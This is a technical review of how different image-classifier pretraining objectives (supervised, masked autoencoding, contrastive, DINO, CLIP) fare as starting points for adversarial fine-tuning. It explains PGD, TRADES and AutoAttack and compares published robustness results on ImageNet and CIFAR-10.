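# Which Pretraining Objectives Make the Best Starting Points for Adversarial Fine-Tuning

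## The kinds of checkpoint and how the comparison is made

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a score for each of a fixed set of classes. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks. They can be very accurate on ordinary photographs and still fail when someone alters the pixels slightly to cause a mistake. The altered picture is called an adversarial example. The usual remedy is adversarial training, in which an attack alters each training picture and the network learns to give the altered picture its correct label.

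Adversarial training takes a lot of computation, and it now often begins from a checkpoint, the saved weights of a network already trained on a large collection of images. This earlier training is called pretraining. In adversarial fine-tuning, the network then learns a particular task on altered images. Dozens of checkpoints are available to download. Some were trained to name the object in a photograph, and others to fill in missing parts of a photograph, to recognise when two crops come from the same photograph, or to match photographs with captions. It is not obvious which kind makes the best start for adversarial fine-tuning, or whether a checkpoint that was better for ordinary use stays better afterwards.

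### Why small changes fool a classifier

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the simplest explanation, which needs only a linear classifier. It multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose a positive sum means "cat" and a negative sum means "dog". A picture has four pixels with values 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and the weights are 0.5, −0.3, 0.2 and −0.4. The sum is 0.30 − 0.15 + 0.08 − 0.20 = 0.03, so the output is "cat".

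An attacker may change each pixel by at most 8/255, or about 0.031. This limit is the perturbation size, written ε (epsilon). The most damaging change lowers every pixel with a positive weight by ε and raises every pixel with a negative weight by ε. Each change lowers the score by ε times the absolute value of that pixel's weight, so the score falls by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, here 8/255 × 1.4 ≈ 0.044. The score is then −0.014, and the answer becomes "dog".

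Unlike the toy picture, a real picture does not have to be close to the boundary for a small change to push it across. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 values. If the weights average 0.01 in size, an ε of only 4/255 can shift the score by about 23.6, because the small changes to each value add up. Random noise of the same size, with a coin toss deciding whether each value goes up or down, typically shifts the score by only about 0.06 because most of the changes cancel.

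Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a linear model that classified handwritten digits as 3s or 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. They used an ε of 0.25, much larger than the usual limit for photographs, because the digits are almost pure black and white and people can still read them after the change.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though not linear, behave linearly enough for the same method to work. Moving each pixel one step in the direction that raises the network's loss (the sign of the gradient) made a deep network misclassify 89.4% of the altered digits. After training on such digits, a network of the same kind misclassified 17.9%. Training on digits with random noise of the same size left the error at 86% or more, so the altered pictures have to come from an attack.

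### The two training losses

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put adversarial training in the form that most later work uses:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

Here θ stands for the network's weights, x for a picture and y for its correct label, both drawn from the data D. The symbol 𝔼 means an average over the data. The perturbation δ can be any change in the set S, which here contains every change that moves no pixel by more than ε. L is the loss, normally cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. The inner maximum is the attack, which looks for the worst allowed change to each picture. The outer minimum is the training, which adjusts the weights to keep the loss low even under the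 worst change. When L is cross-entropy on the altered pictures alone, this is classic adversarial training.

For a linear classifier the inner maximum has the exact answer worked out above. For a deep network nobody has a formula, so the attack searches by projected gradient descent (PGD):

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

At step t, the attack computes the gradient ∇ₓL at the altered picture xᵗ and moves each pixel by the step size α in the direction of the gradient's sign. If this puts a pixel more than ε from its original value, the projection Π moves it back to that limit. Mądry and colleagues started each search from a random point near the original picture. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, they trained with seven steps of size 2 and an ε of 8, on the 0-to-255 pixel scale.

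Mądry and colleagues' wide residual network reached 95.2% accuracy on unmodified CIFAR-10 test images (clean accuracy) after ordinary training. After adversarial training, its clean accuracy was 87.3%, and its accuracy on images altered by a 20-step PGD attack (robust accuracy) was 45.8%. Robust accuracy means little without the attack and ε used to measure it. Network size also mattered. Some of the very small networks they trained against PGD gave every image the same label.

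The main alternative to the classic loss is TRADES, from Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. For one picture it reads, in the notation now common:

$$L_{\mathrm{CE}}(f_\theta(x),\, y) \;+\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x')\right)$$

The term on the left is cross-entropy on the unmodified picture x, where f_θ(x) is the network's list of class probabilities. On the right, x′ is the altered picture, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how much the network's probabilities for x′ differ from those for x, with zero meaning they are identical. The weight β sets how much this difference counts. Only the left-hand term uses the label, so TRADES trains the network to classify clean pictures correctly and to keep its predictions stable when those pictures are altered slightly.

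The value of β strongly affects both clean and robust accuracy. With a ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, on CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues obtained 91.3% clean and 26.5% robust accuracy at β = 0.1, 87.0% and 44.7% at β = 1, and 81.7% and 50.6% at β = 5. If one checkpoint were fine-tuned at β = 1 and another at β = 5, the difference between their results would mostly be due to β.

Zhang and colleagues also split robust error into ordinary error on clean pictures and the share of pictures that the network gets right but that lie within ε of a wrong answer. Robust accuracy can therefore never exceed clean accuracy, and two networks with the same robust accuracy can differ in both parts. For example, a network that scores 80% on clean pictures and loses 30 points under attack has the same 50% robust accuracy as one that scores 65% and loses 15.

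### What each checkpoint learned to do

This report discusses two families of network. Convolutional networks, such as ResNet and the newer ConvNeXt, slide small filters across the image. Vision transformers (ViTs) split the image into square patches, typically 16 by 16 pixels, and exchange information among all the patches. Most of the objectives below can train either kind, but masked autoencoding, in its usual form, relies on a ViT's patches.

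Supervised pretraining is the oldest approach. The network predicts a photograph's class, and a cross-entropy loss compares the prediction with a label that a person supplied. ImageNet-1k, the usual dataset, has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. The larger ImageNet collection, called both ImageNet-21k and ImageNet-22k, has roughly 14 million images in about 21,800 classes. Some supervised checkpoints are trained only on the larger set, and others are then trained further on ImageNet-1k.

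A masked autoencoder (MAE) needs no labels. *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2021) introduced a version that removes a random 75% of each image's patches. The masking rate is high because a network could fill in just a few missing patches by copying from their neighbours. A large network, the encoder, processes the remaining patches, and a much smaller one, the decoder, tries to reconstruct the missing pixels. The loss is the mean squared error on the missing patches only. After pretraining, the decoder is discarded and the encoder becomes the checkpoint. He and colleagues pretrained on ImageNet-1k without the labels.

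The accuracy of such a checkpoint depends on how it is adapted. Full fine-tuning updates every weight, whereas linear probing freezes the network and trains only a new final layer. With a large ViT, He and colleagues got 84.9% on ImageNet-1k from full fine-tuning and 73.5% from linear probing. They attribute part of the gap to the last layers of an autoencoder, which specialise in reconstruction and are less useful for recognition.

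Contrastive learning also does without labels. SimCLR, the method of Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, takes a batch of N photographs and makes two altered views of each by cropping, distorting the colours and blurring. The network turns each of the 2N views into a list of numbers, z. For two views i and j of the same photograph, the loss is

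$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_k)/\tau)}$$

where sim is the cosine similarity between two lists and τ, the temperature, controls how sharply the loss separates near from far. The sum runs over every other view in the batch. The loss is small only when view i lies much closer to its twin than to the views of other photographs, which are the negatives. A batch of 8,192 photographs supplies 16,382 negatives for each pair. The colour distortion has a purpose too. Crops of one photograph tend to share their colours, and without it a network could pair them by colour alone.

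*Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning* (2019) introduced MoCo, which uses fewer computing resources to get its negatives. MoCo keeps a queue of features from recent batches. A second copy of the network produces those features, and its weights follow the first copy's slowly so that old and new entries in the queue remain comparable.

DINO is the best-known example of self-distillation. Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021) trained it on ImageNet without labels in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*. It uses two networks with the same architecture, a student and a teacher. The teacher receives large crops of a photograph. The student receives those plus several small crops, and has to predict the teacher's output for a different crop of the same photograph. Gradients update only the student. The teacher's weights are a running average of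 the student's, θ_t ← λθ_t + (1 − λ)θ_s, with λ starting at 0.996 and rising to 1.

Strictly, DINO is not a contrastive method, because it has no negatives, meaning other photographs whose outputs are pushed away. People often file it under contrastive learning because, like SimCLR, it compares views of one photograph, and its slowly moving teacher is a device that MoCo had used before it. The term is also used loosely. He and colleagues, in their account of earlier work, let "contrastive" include methods that model only the similarity between views. Any method that trains two views to agree has to stop the model from giving every photograph the same output. SimCLR and MoCo do this by pushing different photographs apart. DINO instead adjusts the teacher's output through centring, which stops any one dimension from dominating, and sharpening, which stops the output from going flat. Caron and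 colleagues wrote that they "do not have a queue nor a contrastive loss". A later review, *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (2025), marks DINO as self-distillation and not as contrastive, and *Foundations and Models in Modern Computer Vision* (2025) calls it a landmark of non-contrastive learning. A good result for DINO after adversarial fine-tuning is therefore not evidence about SimCLR or MoCo.

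CLIP is contrastive in the strict sense, but it compares pictures with text. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) collected 400 million pictures from the internet with their accompanying text. One network encodes the pictures and another encodes the texts. A batch of N pairs has N × N possible pairings, of which N are correct. The loss raises the similarity of the correct pairings and lowers that of the rest. Their batches held 32,768 pairs.

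Unlike the other checkpoints, CLIP has a text encoder, which lets it classify pictures into new categories without training on them. One encodes the name of each category as text and picks the name whose encoding is closest to the picture's. Accuracy measured this way, with no training on the dataset in question, is called zero-shot accuracy. Radford and colleagues matched the original ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet zero-shot, without using any of ImageNet's 1.28 million training examples.

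All the checkpoints described so far are standard checkpoints, meaning they were pretrained without adversarial attacks. A robust checkpoint has already been adversarially trained, usually on ImageNet-1k with labels. Robust checkpoints are included here only as a benchmark for the results standard checkpoints can reach.

### Measuring robust accuracy

Measured robust accuracy is always an upper estimate, because an attack may fail on an image that a stronger attack would break. PGD is weak in some predictable situations. Its step size is fixed, and a bad choice keeps the attack from making progress. It also follows the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, which can shrink to zero when a network is extremely confident, leaving the attack without a direction to move in.

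*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) addresses the first problem with APGD, a version of PGD that sets its own step size. APGD starts with steps of 2ε and checks its progress at intervals. If too few recent steps have raised the loss, it halves the step size and resumes from the best point so far. For the second problem, the paper introduces a different loss that depends on the differences between class scores and does not change when a network multiplies all its scores by a constant.

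They then combined four attacks into AutoAttack:

- APGD on the cross-entropy loss.
- APGD on the new loss, aimed in turn at nine wrong classes.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that produces a mistake.
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients and searches at random, with up to 5,000 queries per picture.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. When Croce and Hein ran the ensemble on 49 published models, robust accuracy was more than 10 points below the reported figure for 13 models and more than 30 points below it for eight. The TRADES model for CIFAR-10 did comparatively well, falling from a reported 56.43% to 53.08%. Another model kept 89.48% accuracy under APGD with cross-entropy but 0.00% under the version that targets wrong classes, so running only the first attack would have missed the failure.

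Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) based the public leaderboard in *RobustBench* on AutoAttack, which *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) still describes as a popular benchmark. Croce and colleagues also invite attacks tailored to a particular model, especially where AutoAttack flags that it may have overestimated the model's robustness.

The ensemble is slow, so researchers often run it on about 1,000 test images. At a robust accuracy near 50%, the standard error is then about 1.6 points, so a one-point difference between two checkpoints on one such sample is weak evidence that the higher-scoring one is better.

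### What counts as a good starting point

Final clean and robust accuracy are the obvious measures, and for someone who only wants to deploy a classifier they may be enough.

Checkpoints can also be compared by training compute. Each adversarial update needs one forward and backward pass for every step of the attack, plus one for the update itself. Training with a ten-step attack therefore takes about eleven times as much compute as ordinary training, which is consistent with the remark by Zhang and colleagues that adversarial training is typically more than ten times slower. On ImageNet-1k, 50 epochs (rounds through the data) require 64 million such passes in ordinary training and about 704 million with a ten-step attack. A checkpoint that reaches the same accuracy in half the epochs saves a lot of money. The comparison excludes the cost of pretraining when the checkpoint is free to download.

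The remaining measure is how much of a checkpoint's original advantage survives. Two simple quantities capture it. The survival ratio is a checkpoint's clean accuracy after adversarial fine-tuning divided by its clean accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning on the same dataset:

$$\text{survival ratio} = \frac{\text{clean accuracy after adversarial fine-tuning}}{\text{clean accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning}}$$

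The other quantity is the gap in clean accuracy between two checkpoints, measured after ordinary fine-tuning ("before") and again after adversarial fine-tuning ("after"). For example, checkpoint A might reach 88% before and 70% after, while checkpoint B reaches 84% and 71%. Their survival ratios are 0.80 and 0.85, and the gap changes from 4 points in A's favour to 1 point in B's.

The survival ratio can mislead on its own. A checkpoint whose clean accuracy drops from 60% to 54% has a ratio of 0.90, higher than either A or B, but its accuracy is too low to make it a good choice. Both quantities use clean accuracy because a strong attack usually reduces a model's accuracy to almost zero after ordinary fine-tuning, which leaves no useful baseline for robust accuracy. If an experiment skipped the ordinary run, a published figure from another training recipe can be used instead, but differences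 between the recipes then also affect the result.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

To show that the pretraining objective caused a difference, an experiment has to keep everything else the same. In practice, that means at least the following.

- The architecture, including the size of the network, the patch size and the input resolution. Mądry and colleagues found that larger networks cope better with adversarial training, whatever else changes.
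- The pretraining data: which images, how many, and with what labels or captions.
- The fine-tuning loss, including β if the loss is TRADES.
- The schedule, meaning the number of epochs, the way the learning rate changes, and the strength of the attack during training. A checkpoint that adapts slowly will look bad in a short run.
- The tuning budget. Caron and colleagues saw large swings in accuracy when they varied the learning rate during ordinary evaluation, so a single setting for all checkpoints may simply suit one of them. An equal number of trial runs gives slow networks more compute, and equal compute gives them fewer trials.
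- The attack at test time, its ε, and the test images.

An experimenter can control most of this list, but controlling the pretraining data takes enough money to pretrain every model again. Public checkpoints usually differ in both objective and data. In the forty-checkpoint benchmark of *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025), for example, the base-size ViT with CLIP-style pretraining was trained on LAION-2B, a web collection of about two billion captioned pictures, while the MAE and DINO versions of the same network were trained on ImageNet-1k. If the CLIP checkpoint does better or worse, the cause may be the captions or the quantity and variety of the pictures.

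Comparing MAE, DINO and supervised checkpoints is cleaner when all of them were pretrained on ImageNet-1k, though the length of pretraining can still differ. Kaiming He and colleagues pretrained MAE for 800 epochs in their standard experiments, but trained their from-scratch supervised network for 200.

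## How the checkpoints differ before any adversarial training

A network trained without adversarial examples still classifies some attacked images correctly if the perturbations are small enough. This is its native robustness. Trained robustness is the robustness it has after adversarial training. Several studies compare the native robustness of differently pretrained networks. If their rankings also held for trained robustness, researchers could choose a starting point without adversarially fine-tuning each candidate, which takes far more compute than ordinary fine-tuning.

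### Five vision transformers on ImageNet

Huang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Masked Autoencoders via Test-time Frequency-domain Prompting*, compared five base-size ViTs (ViT-B) with 16-by-16 patches. DeiT is supervised, and MoCo v3 is a later version of MoCo that drops the queue. The other three, MAE, BEiT and PeCo, learn by filling in hidden patches and were each pretrained for 800 epochs. Fine-tuning on ImageNet-1k then ran for 100 epochs, with labels and without adversarial attacks.

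The attacks were very weak by the usual standards, with an ε of 0.5/255 or 1/255. PGD took 20 steps. All figures are percentages.

| Pretraining | Clean | PGD, 0.5/255 | AutoAttack, 0.5/255 | PGD, 1/255 | AutoAttack, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised (DeiT) | 81.8 | 26.2 | 6.1 | 8.8 | 0.1 |
| MoCo v3 | 83.1 | 32.1 | 7.8 | 11.9 | 0.4 |
| BEiT | 83.2 | 25.0 | 4.5 | 6.9 | 0.0 |
| PeCo | 84.5 | 31.2 | 3.9 | 13.1 | 0.1 |
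| MAE | 83.6 | 14.3 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 0.0 |

MAE has the second-highest clean accuracy and the lowest robust accuracy, except where it ties with BEiT at zero. Under PGD at 0.5/255, it is 11.9 points behind the supervised network and 17.8 behind MoCo v3. The paper's best-known figure, an 11.5-point drop for MAE, comes from a chart with no stated ε. Robust accuracies on that chart are 38% to 54%, well above any in the table, so the attack must have been weaker than those in the table.

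Huang and colleagues also tried attacks that limit the overall size of the perturbation (its Euclidean length) rather than the change to any single pixel. Under the smaller of two such PGD attacks, MAE almost tied with the supervised network, at 58.4% against 58.7%. Under AutoAttack, MAE still did worse, at 5.9% against 13.7%. MAE's weakness therefore appears under more than one kind of perturbation, but its size depends a lot on the attack.

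Their explanation starts with what each network has to predict. BEiT and PeCo predict a code for each hidden patch, chosen from a fixed vocabulary of visual patterns, whereas MAE predicts the patch's pixels. Pixels contain fine texture and noise as well as the outlines of objects, so MAE has to learn the fine detail too. This detail is in the medium and high frequencies of an image, where adversarial perturbations mostly lie.

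To check this, Huang and colleagues removed the fine detail from clean photographs, and MAE lost more accuracy than the other networks. That is only a correlation. In a better test, they added a term to the pretraining loss that compares MAE's reconstruction with the original through the features of a small pretrained ViT, which gives less weight to exact pixel values. After ordinary fine-tuning, PGD accuracy at 1/255 rose from 1.9% to 9.3%, slightly above the supervised network, and clean accuracy did not fall. The prediction target seems to matter, although the new term also brings in what the small ViT learned from its own training.

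Part of MAE's weakness may come from fine-tuning. Under attack, the features in its last three layers moved much further than those of BEiT and PeCo. Huang and colleagues note that the usual MAE recipe fine-tunes the pretrained layers with larger learning rates, and they suspect that this changes the last layers the most. The experiment doesn't show how MAE would score with BEiT's fine-tuning settings.

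### Seven self-supervised objectives on a ResNet

Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, covered more objectives, mostly with a ResNet-50. They tested SimCLR, MoCo v3, DINO and four methods not yet described here. BYOL is a self-distillation method, like DINO. SwAV trains the network to assign two views of a photograph to the same cluster. Barlow Twins and VICReg keep the features uncorrelated so that the network doesn't produce the same output for every image. All seven checkpoints were pretrained on ImageNet-1k without labels, and the baseline was a supervised ResNet-50. For the ImageNet tests, the researchers froze the self-supervised networks and trained a linear classifier on top.

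The test used 34 attack settings. Eighteen compute a separate perturbation for each picture, and sixteen are universal attacks, which use one perturbation for the whole dataset. Average accuracy across all 34 was 40.5% for MoCo v3, 38.9% for BYOL, 37.0% for VICReg and 36.5% for Barlow Twins. The supervised network averaged 34.5%, above DINO (34.2%), SwAV (32.6%) and SimCLR (32.1%).

These numbers don't fully support Çağatan and colleagues' claim that self-supervised models "consistently demonstrate greater adversarial robustness" than supervised ones. They prefer to measure the percentage of clean accuracy lost, which favors SimCLR because its clean accuracy is low. Even by that measure, DINO only ties with the supervised network and SwAV is still less robust. Mehlman and Narayanan (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Self Supervised Learning Features*, also found contrastive features more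 resistant than supervised ones. MoCo v3's results here fit that finding, but SimCLR's do not, at least in absolute accuracy.

An average over such different attacks is also hard to interpret. Changing one pixel lowered the supervised network's score by only 3 points, while another attack reduced all eight scores to exactly zero. The 20-step PGD results are easier to compare with other work. The eight networks scored between 25.7% and 42.4% at an ε of 0.25 (presumably in units of 1/255), and between 0.2% and 1.5% at an ε of 1.

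The difference between MoCo v3 and DINO was one of the clearest, but its direction depended on the architecture. Under the weaker PGD attack, MoCo v3 beat DINO by 42.4% to 25.7% on a ResNet-50, but DINO won by 57.9% to 45.1% on a ViT-B.

Çağatan and colleagues later added MAE and DINOv2, a successor to DINO, and found neither consistently strong nor consistently weak. They are cautious about both results. In their supplement, they explain that DINOv2 was trained on more than 140 million images, and that its smaller versions were trained to imitate the largest one. MAE does poorly under linear probing, so they tested it with partial fine-tuning, which updates some of the layers, and its results were roughly average.

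### Why the two studies disagree about MAE

Huang and colleagues found MAE far behind, while Çağatan and colleagues found it roughly average, but they tested the models differently. Huang and colleagues updated every weight and relied mainly on gradient attacks at fixed sizes. Çağatan and colleagues left most networks frozen and included many attacks that barely affected any model, which pulls all the averages closer together.

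Both studies tested a ViT-B pretrained with MoCo v3, and the results suggest how much the first difference matters. Under 20-step PGD at an ε of 1, the network kept 11.9% accuracy when fully fine-tuned in Huang and colleagues' study and 1.1% when frozen in Çağatan and colleagues' study. The set-ups may differ in other ways, such as the attack's step size, but the gap of almost 11 points is larger than the 7-point gap between MAE and the supervised network under the same attack in Huang and colleagues' results.

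Full fine-tuning can also reorder the checkpoints. Çağatan and colleagues adapted their eight ResNets to CIFAR-10 both with frozen features and with full fine-tuning, then attacked them with a single gradient step at an ε of 0.25. The supervised network was the most robust with frozen features (42.8%) but the least robust after full fine-tuning (62.3%), while SwAV went from last (19.4%) to first (79.9%). On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the fully fine-tuned supervised network came third and SwAV fourth.

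### What happens during ordinary fine-tuning

Robustness also changes during fine-tuning. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (Li, Noirot Ferrand et al., 2025) tracked a ViT-B pretrained on ImageNet-21k as it learned new datasets, attacking it every 50 steps early on with 15-step PGD at 1/255. On Caltech256, a photo dataset with about 256 classes, robust accuracy rose to about 25% near step 400, then fell to about 10% by the end, while clean accuracy climbed to around 90%. Robust accuracy fell steeply on datasets of bird species and dog breeds and gently on CIFAR-10.

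Any comparison of checkpoints depends on when training stops. The same network can score 25% or 10% at different stopping points, and a checkpoint that adapts slowly could look robust only because it has not finished adapting. Li and colleagues used a single checkpoint, so they cannot say whether the curve has the same shape for MAE or DINO.

They explain the fall through non-robust features, which are patterns that help to predict the label but that a tiny perturbation can reverse. Their simple model has a label y of +1 or −1 and d weak features, each with mean ηy and variance 1. If η is 0.0233, a single feature predicts the label correctly about 51% of the time. The average of 10,000 independent features of this kind is correct 99% of the time. An attacker who shifts every feature by only 0.0466 in the wrong direction reverses the average, and accuracy falls to 1%. In general, 99% accuracy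 requires

$$\eta \geq \frac{2.33}{\sqrt{k+d}}$$

where k is the number of weights that fine-tuning updates. Li and colleagues infer that updating more weights lets the network rely on even weaker features, which makes it more fragile. Their own experiments fit this only partly. Linear probing updates the fewest weights, yet among seven fine-tuning methods it gave the worst balance of accuracy and robustness on three of five datasets.

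They also suggest that the pretrained features are more robust than the fragile ones the network learns from the new dataset. *ImageNet Pre-training Also Transfers Non-robustness* (Zhang, Sang and colleagues, 2023) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It compared a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet with labels to one trained from scratch. The comparison covered seven datasets and measured robust accuracy using ten-step PGD at an ε of 0.5 (again presumably out of 255). On photographs of cars, pretraining raised clean accuracy from 74.5% to 81.3% but lowered robust accuracy from 53.6% to 18.6%. On CIFAR-10, it left clean accuracy at about 95% but lowered robust accuracy from 57.3% to 1.3%.

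To find where the fragility came from, Jiaming Zhang and colleagues computed a universal perturbation on the pretrained network before fine-tuning. The perturbation also fooled the fine-tuned networks but had little effect on those trained from scratch, so the fine-tuned networks must have inherited some of the features it exploits. Freezing the pretrained features and training only the last layer gave even lower robust accuracy on all seven datasets, which seems inconsistent with the idea that the pretrained features are the robust part. Fine-tuning may still add to the fragility if the network learns to depend more on the fragile features it inherits.

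On several datasets, pretraining appears to reduce robustness less under AutoAttack than under PGD. At the same ε, the network trained from scratch on cars drops from 53.6% accuracy under PGD to 3.5% under AutoAttack, where the pretrained network has 2.5%. Most of the from-scratch network's apparent robustness came from PGD failing to find adversarial examples. On flowers, the pretrained network does better under AutoAttack, with 11.4% against 3.5%. Pretraining still clearly reduces robustness on CIFAR-10, where accuracy under AutoAttack is 18.6% for the network trained from scratch and 0.4% for the pretrained one.

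### The differences disappear at 4/255

Most adversarial fine-tuning uses an ε of 4/255 or 8/255, and at that size the checkpoints have almost no robustness to compare before adversarial training. In the ImageNet results of Huang and colleagues, all five networks have between 0.0% and 0.4% accuracy under AutoAttack at 1/255. Their true robust accuracy at 4/255 cannot be any higher, because every perturbation allowed at 1/255 is also allowed at 4/255.

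PGD can make a standard checkpoint look more robust than it is on easier datasets. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned MAE on a dataset of 47 kinds of texture and attacked it at 4/255. Its accuracy was 39.4% under PGD but only 5.2% under AutoAttack. On a dataset of 200 bird species, the figures were 17.8% and 0.2%. If a standard checkpoint seems to resist PGD at 4/255 after ordinary fine-tuning, the attack most likely failed to find adversarial examples that exist.

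### Whether native robustness predicts trained robustness

None of the comparisons above include adversarial fine-tuning, so they can't show whether the natively robust checkpoints also do better after it. If MAE depends on fine detail, it may have more to unlearn during adversarial training and end up behind. But adversarial training penalises that dependence, and a long enough run might remove it, in which case MAE's good clean accuracy would matter most.

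The closest available evidence on whether this ranking survives adversarial fine-tuning comes from Çağatan and colleagues, who compared the share of accuracy each network lost to perturbations on ImageNet with the share it lost after full, ordinary fine-tuning on other datasets. The rank correlation was 0.88 for universal perturbations but 0.12 for perturbations made separately for each picture, the kind that adversarial training normally uses. If ordinary fine-tuning can erase the ranking, adversarial fine-tuning probably can too. However, the evidence is thin because, with only eight networks, the correlation of 0.12 has a 95% interval of roughly −0.6 to 0.8.

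A proper test would measure the robustness of the same checkpoints on the same dataset, once after ordinary full fine-tuning and once after adversarial fine-tuning. The first measurement should use AutoAttack at 0.5/255 or less, where scores still differ between checkpoints, and the second should use AutoAttack at 4/255 or 8/255. Besides the usual controls, the test would need several runs per checkpoint. The analysis would also have to account for clean accuracy, which could by itself explain a correlation between the two measurements.

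Testing whether the native ranking predicts the ranking after adversarial training also requires enough checkpoints. With only five, the two rankings would match, or differ by one swap of neighbours, one time in 24 by chance. With twenty, a rank correlation of about 0.45 would stand out from chance. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* reports scores after adversarial training for forty checkpoints, but its rankings come from small datasets, so the native scores would have to be measured on those datasets too.

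## Early tests of self-supervised starting points on CIFAR-10

Researchers began adversarially fine-tuning pretrained networks around 2019, mostly on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Each dataset has 50,000 training images of 32 by 32 pixels, small enough to keep the computation for adversarial training manageable. Four papers from 2019 to 2021 each promote some form of adversarial pretraining and include standard checkpoints only as controls, if at all.

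### Supervised pretraining that was already adversarial

Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019), in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, reported the largest gains. They shrank ImageNet images to 32 by 32 pixels, trained a wide residual network on them with labels, then adversarially fine-tuned the network for five epochs. Under a 20-step PGD attack at 8/255, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 57.4%, compared with 45.8% for adversarial training from random weights. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 33.5% and 24.3%. Clean accuracy hardly changed on either dataset.

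The ImageNet training was adversarial too, despite the paper's general title, so these gains are for a robust checkpoint. Hendrycks and colleagues dismiss standard pretraining in one sentence, saying that without an attack at this stage it "does not provide substantial robustness", and they give no figures.

Their fine-tuning schedule may be part of the reason. They fine-tuned for only five epochs at a learning rate of 0.001, whereas their full adversarial training ran for 100 epochs and started at 0.1. A robust checkpoint needs few changes. When they froze the pretrained network and adversarially trained only its last layer, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was already 46.6%, slightly above the result from random weights. A standard checkpoint would have to acquire nearly all of its robustness in those five epochs.

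The 11.6-point gain on CIFAR-10 may also be overstated. The figures for random weights are identical to those Mądry and colleagues published two years earlier, so they may come from the older network and its training recipe. An outside researcher, Marius Mosbach, attacked the pretrained network with 100 steps of PGD from 1,000 random starting points, and its robust accuracy fell to 52.9% on a sample of 1,000 images.

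### Selfie, rotation and jigsaw

Tianlong Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness*, did report figures for standard checkpoints. They used three self-supervised tasks that are older than SimCLR:

- Selfie hides patches of a picture, and the network chooses which patch belongs in each gap.
- Rotation turns the picture by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, and the network names the angle.
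- Jigsaw shuffles the patches, and the network identifies the order they are in.

The experiment tested each combination of pretraining (none, standard or adversarial) and fine-tuning (standard or adversarial). Fine-tuning either updated the whole network or left the pretrained layers frozen. The classifier was a ResNet-50 that took only its first three blocks from the pretrained checkpoint. The table below covers full fine-tuning, with robust accuracy measured under 20-step PGD at 8/255 (the paper prints 8/225, presumably a misprint). Robust accuracy after standard fine-tuning was 0.00% in every row.

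| Pretraining | Clean, ordinary fine-tuning | Clean, adversarial fine-tuning | Robust, adversarial fine-tuning | Epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.24 | 84.72 | 47.22 | 99 |
| Selfie, standard | 95.09 | 85.56 | 50.42 | 60 |
| Selfie, adversarial | 94.69 | 86.02 | 51.05 | 50 |
| Rotation, standard | 95.45 | 86.66 | 50.95 | 45 |
| Rotation, adversarial | 94.79 | 85.66 | 50.40 | 46 |
| Jigsaw, standard | 93.93 | 85.18 | 50.94 | 46 |
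| Jigsaw, adversarial | 93.06 | 84.50 | 49.61 | 48 |

Standard pretraining raised robust accuracy by 3.2 to 3.7 points and clean accuracy by 0.5 to 1.9 points. With 10,000 test images, the standard error is about 0.5 points, so the choice of test images is unlikely to explain the robust gain. Adversarial pretraining added little. Compared with standard pretraining, it raised robust accuracy by 0.6 points for Selfie and lowered it by 0.6 for rotation and 1.3 for jigsaw. Standard Selfie pretraining accounts for 3.20 points of the 3.83-point gain that Tianlong Chen and colleagues highlight for adversarial Selfie pretraining.

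The jigsaw rows are less reliable than the others. The paper repeats the same figures for standard jigsaw pretraining in a table about a different kind of pretraining, and elsewhere it gives 83.74% clean accuracy and 48.83% robust accuracy for adversarial jigsaw pretraining.

Rotation's advantage over random weights in clean accuracy was 1.2 points after ordinary fine-tuning and 1.9 points after adversarial fine-tuning. The survival ratios for random weights and the three standard checkpoints were all between 0.90 and 0.91.

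All the pretraining in this table used the CIFAR-10 training images without their labels. The pretrained networks were therefore trained on no more images than the randomly initialized network, so any real gain must come from the pretraining task or the extra training time.

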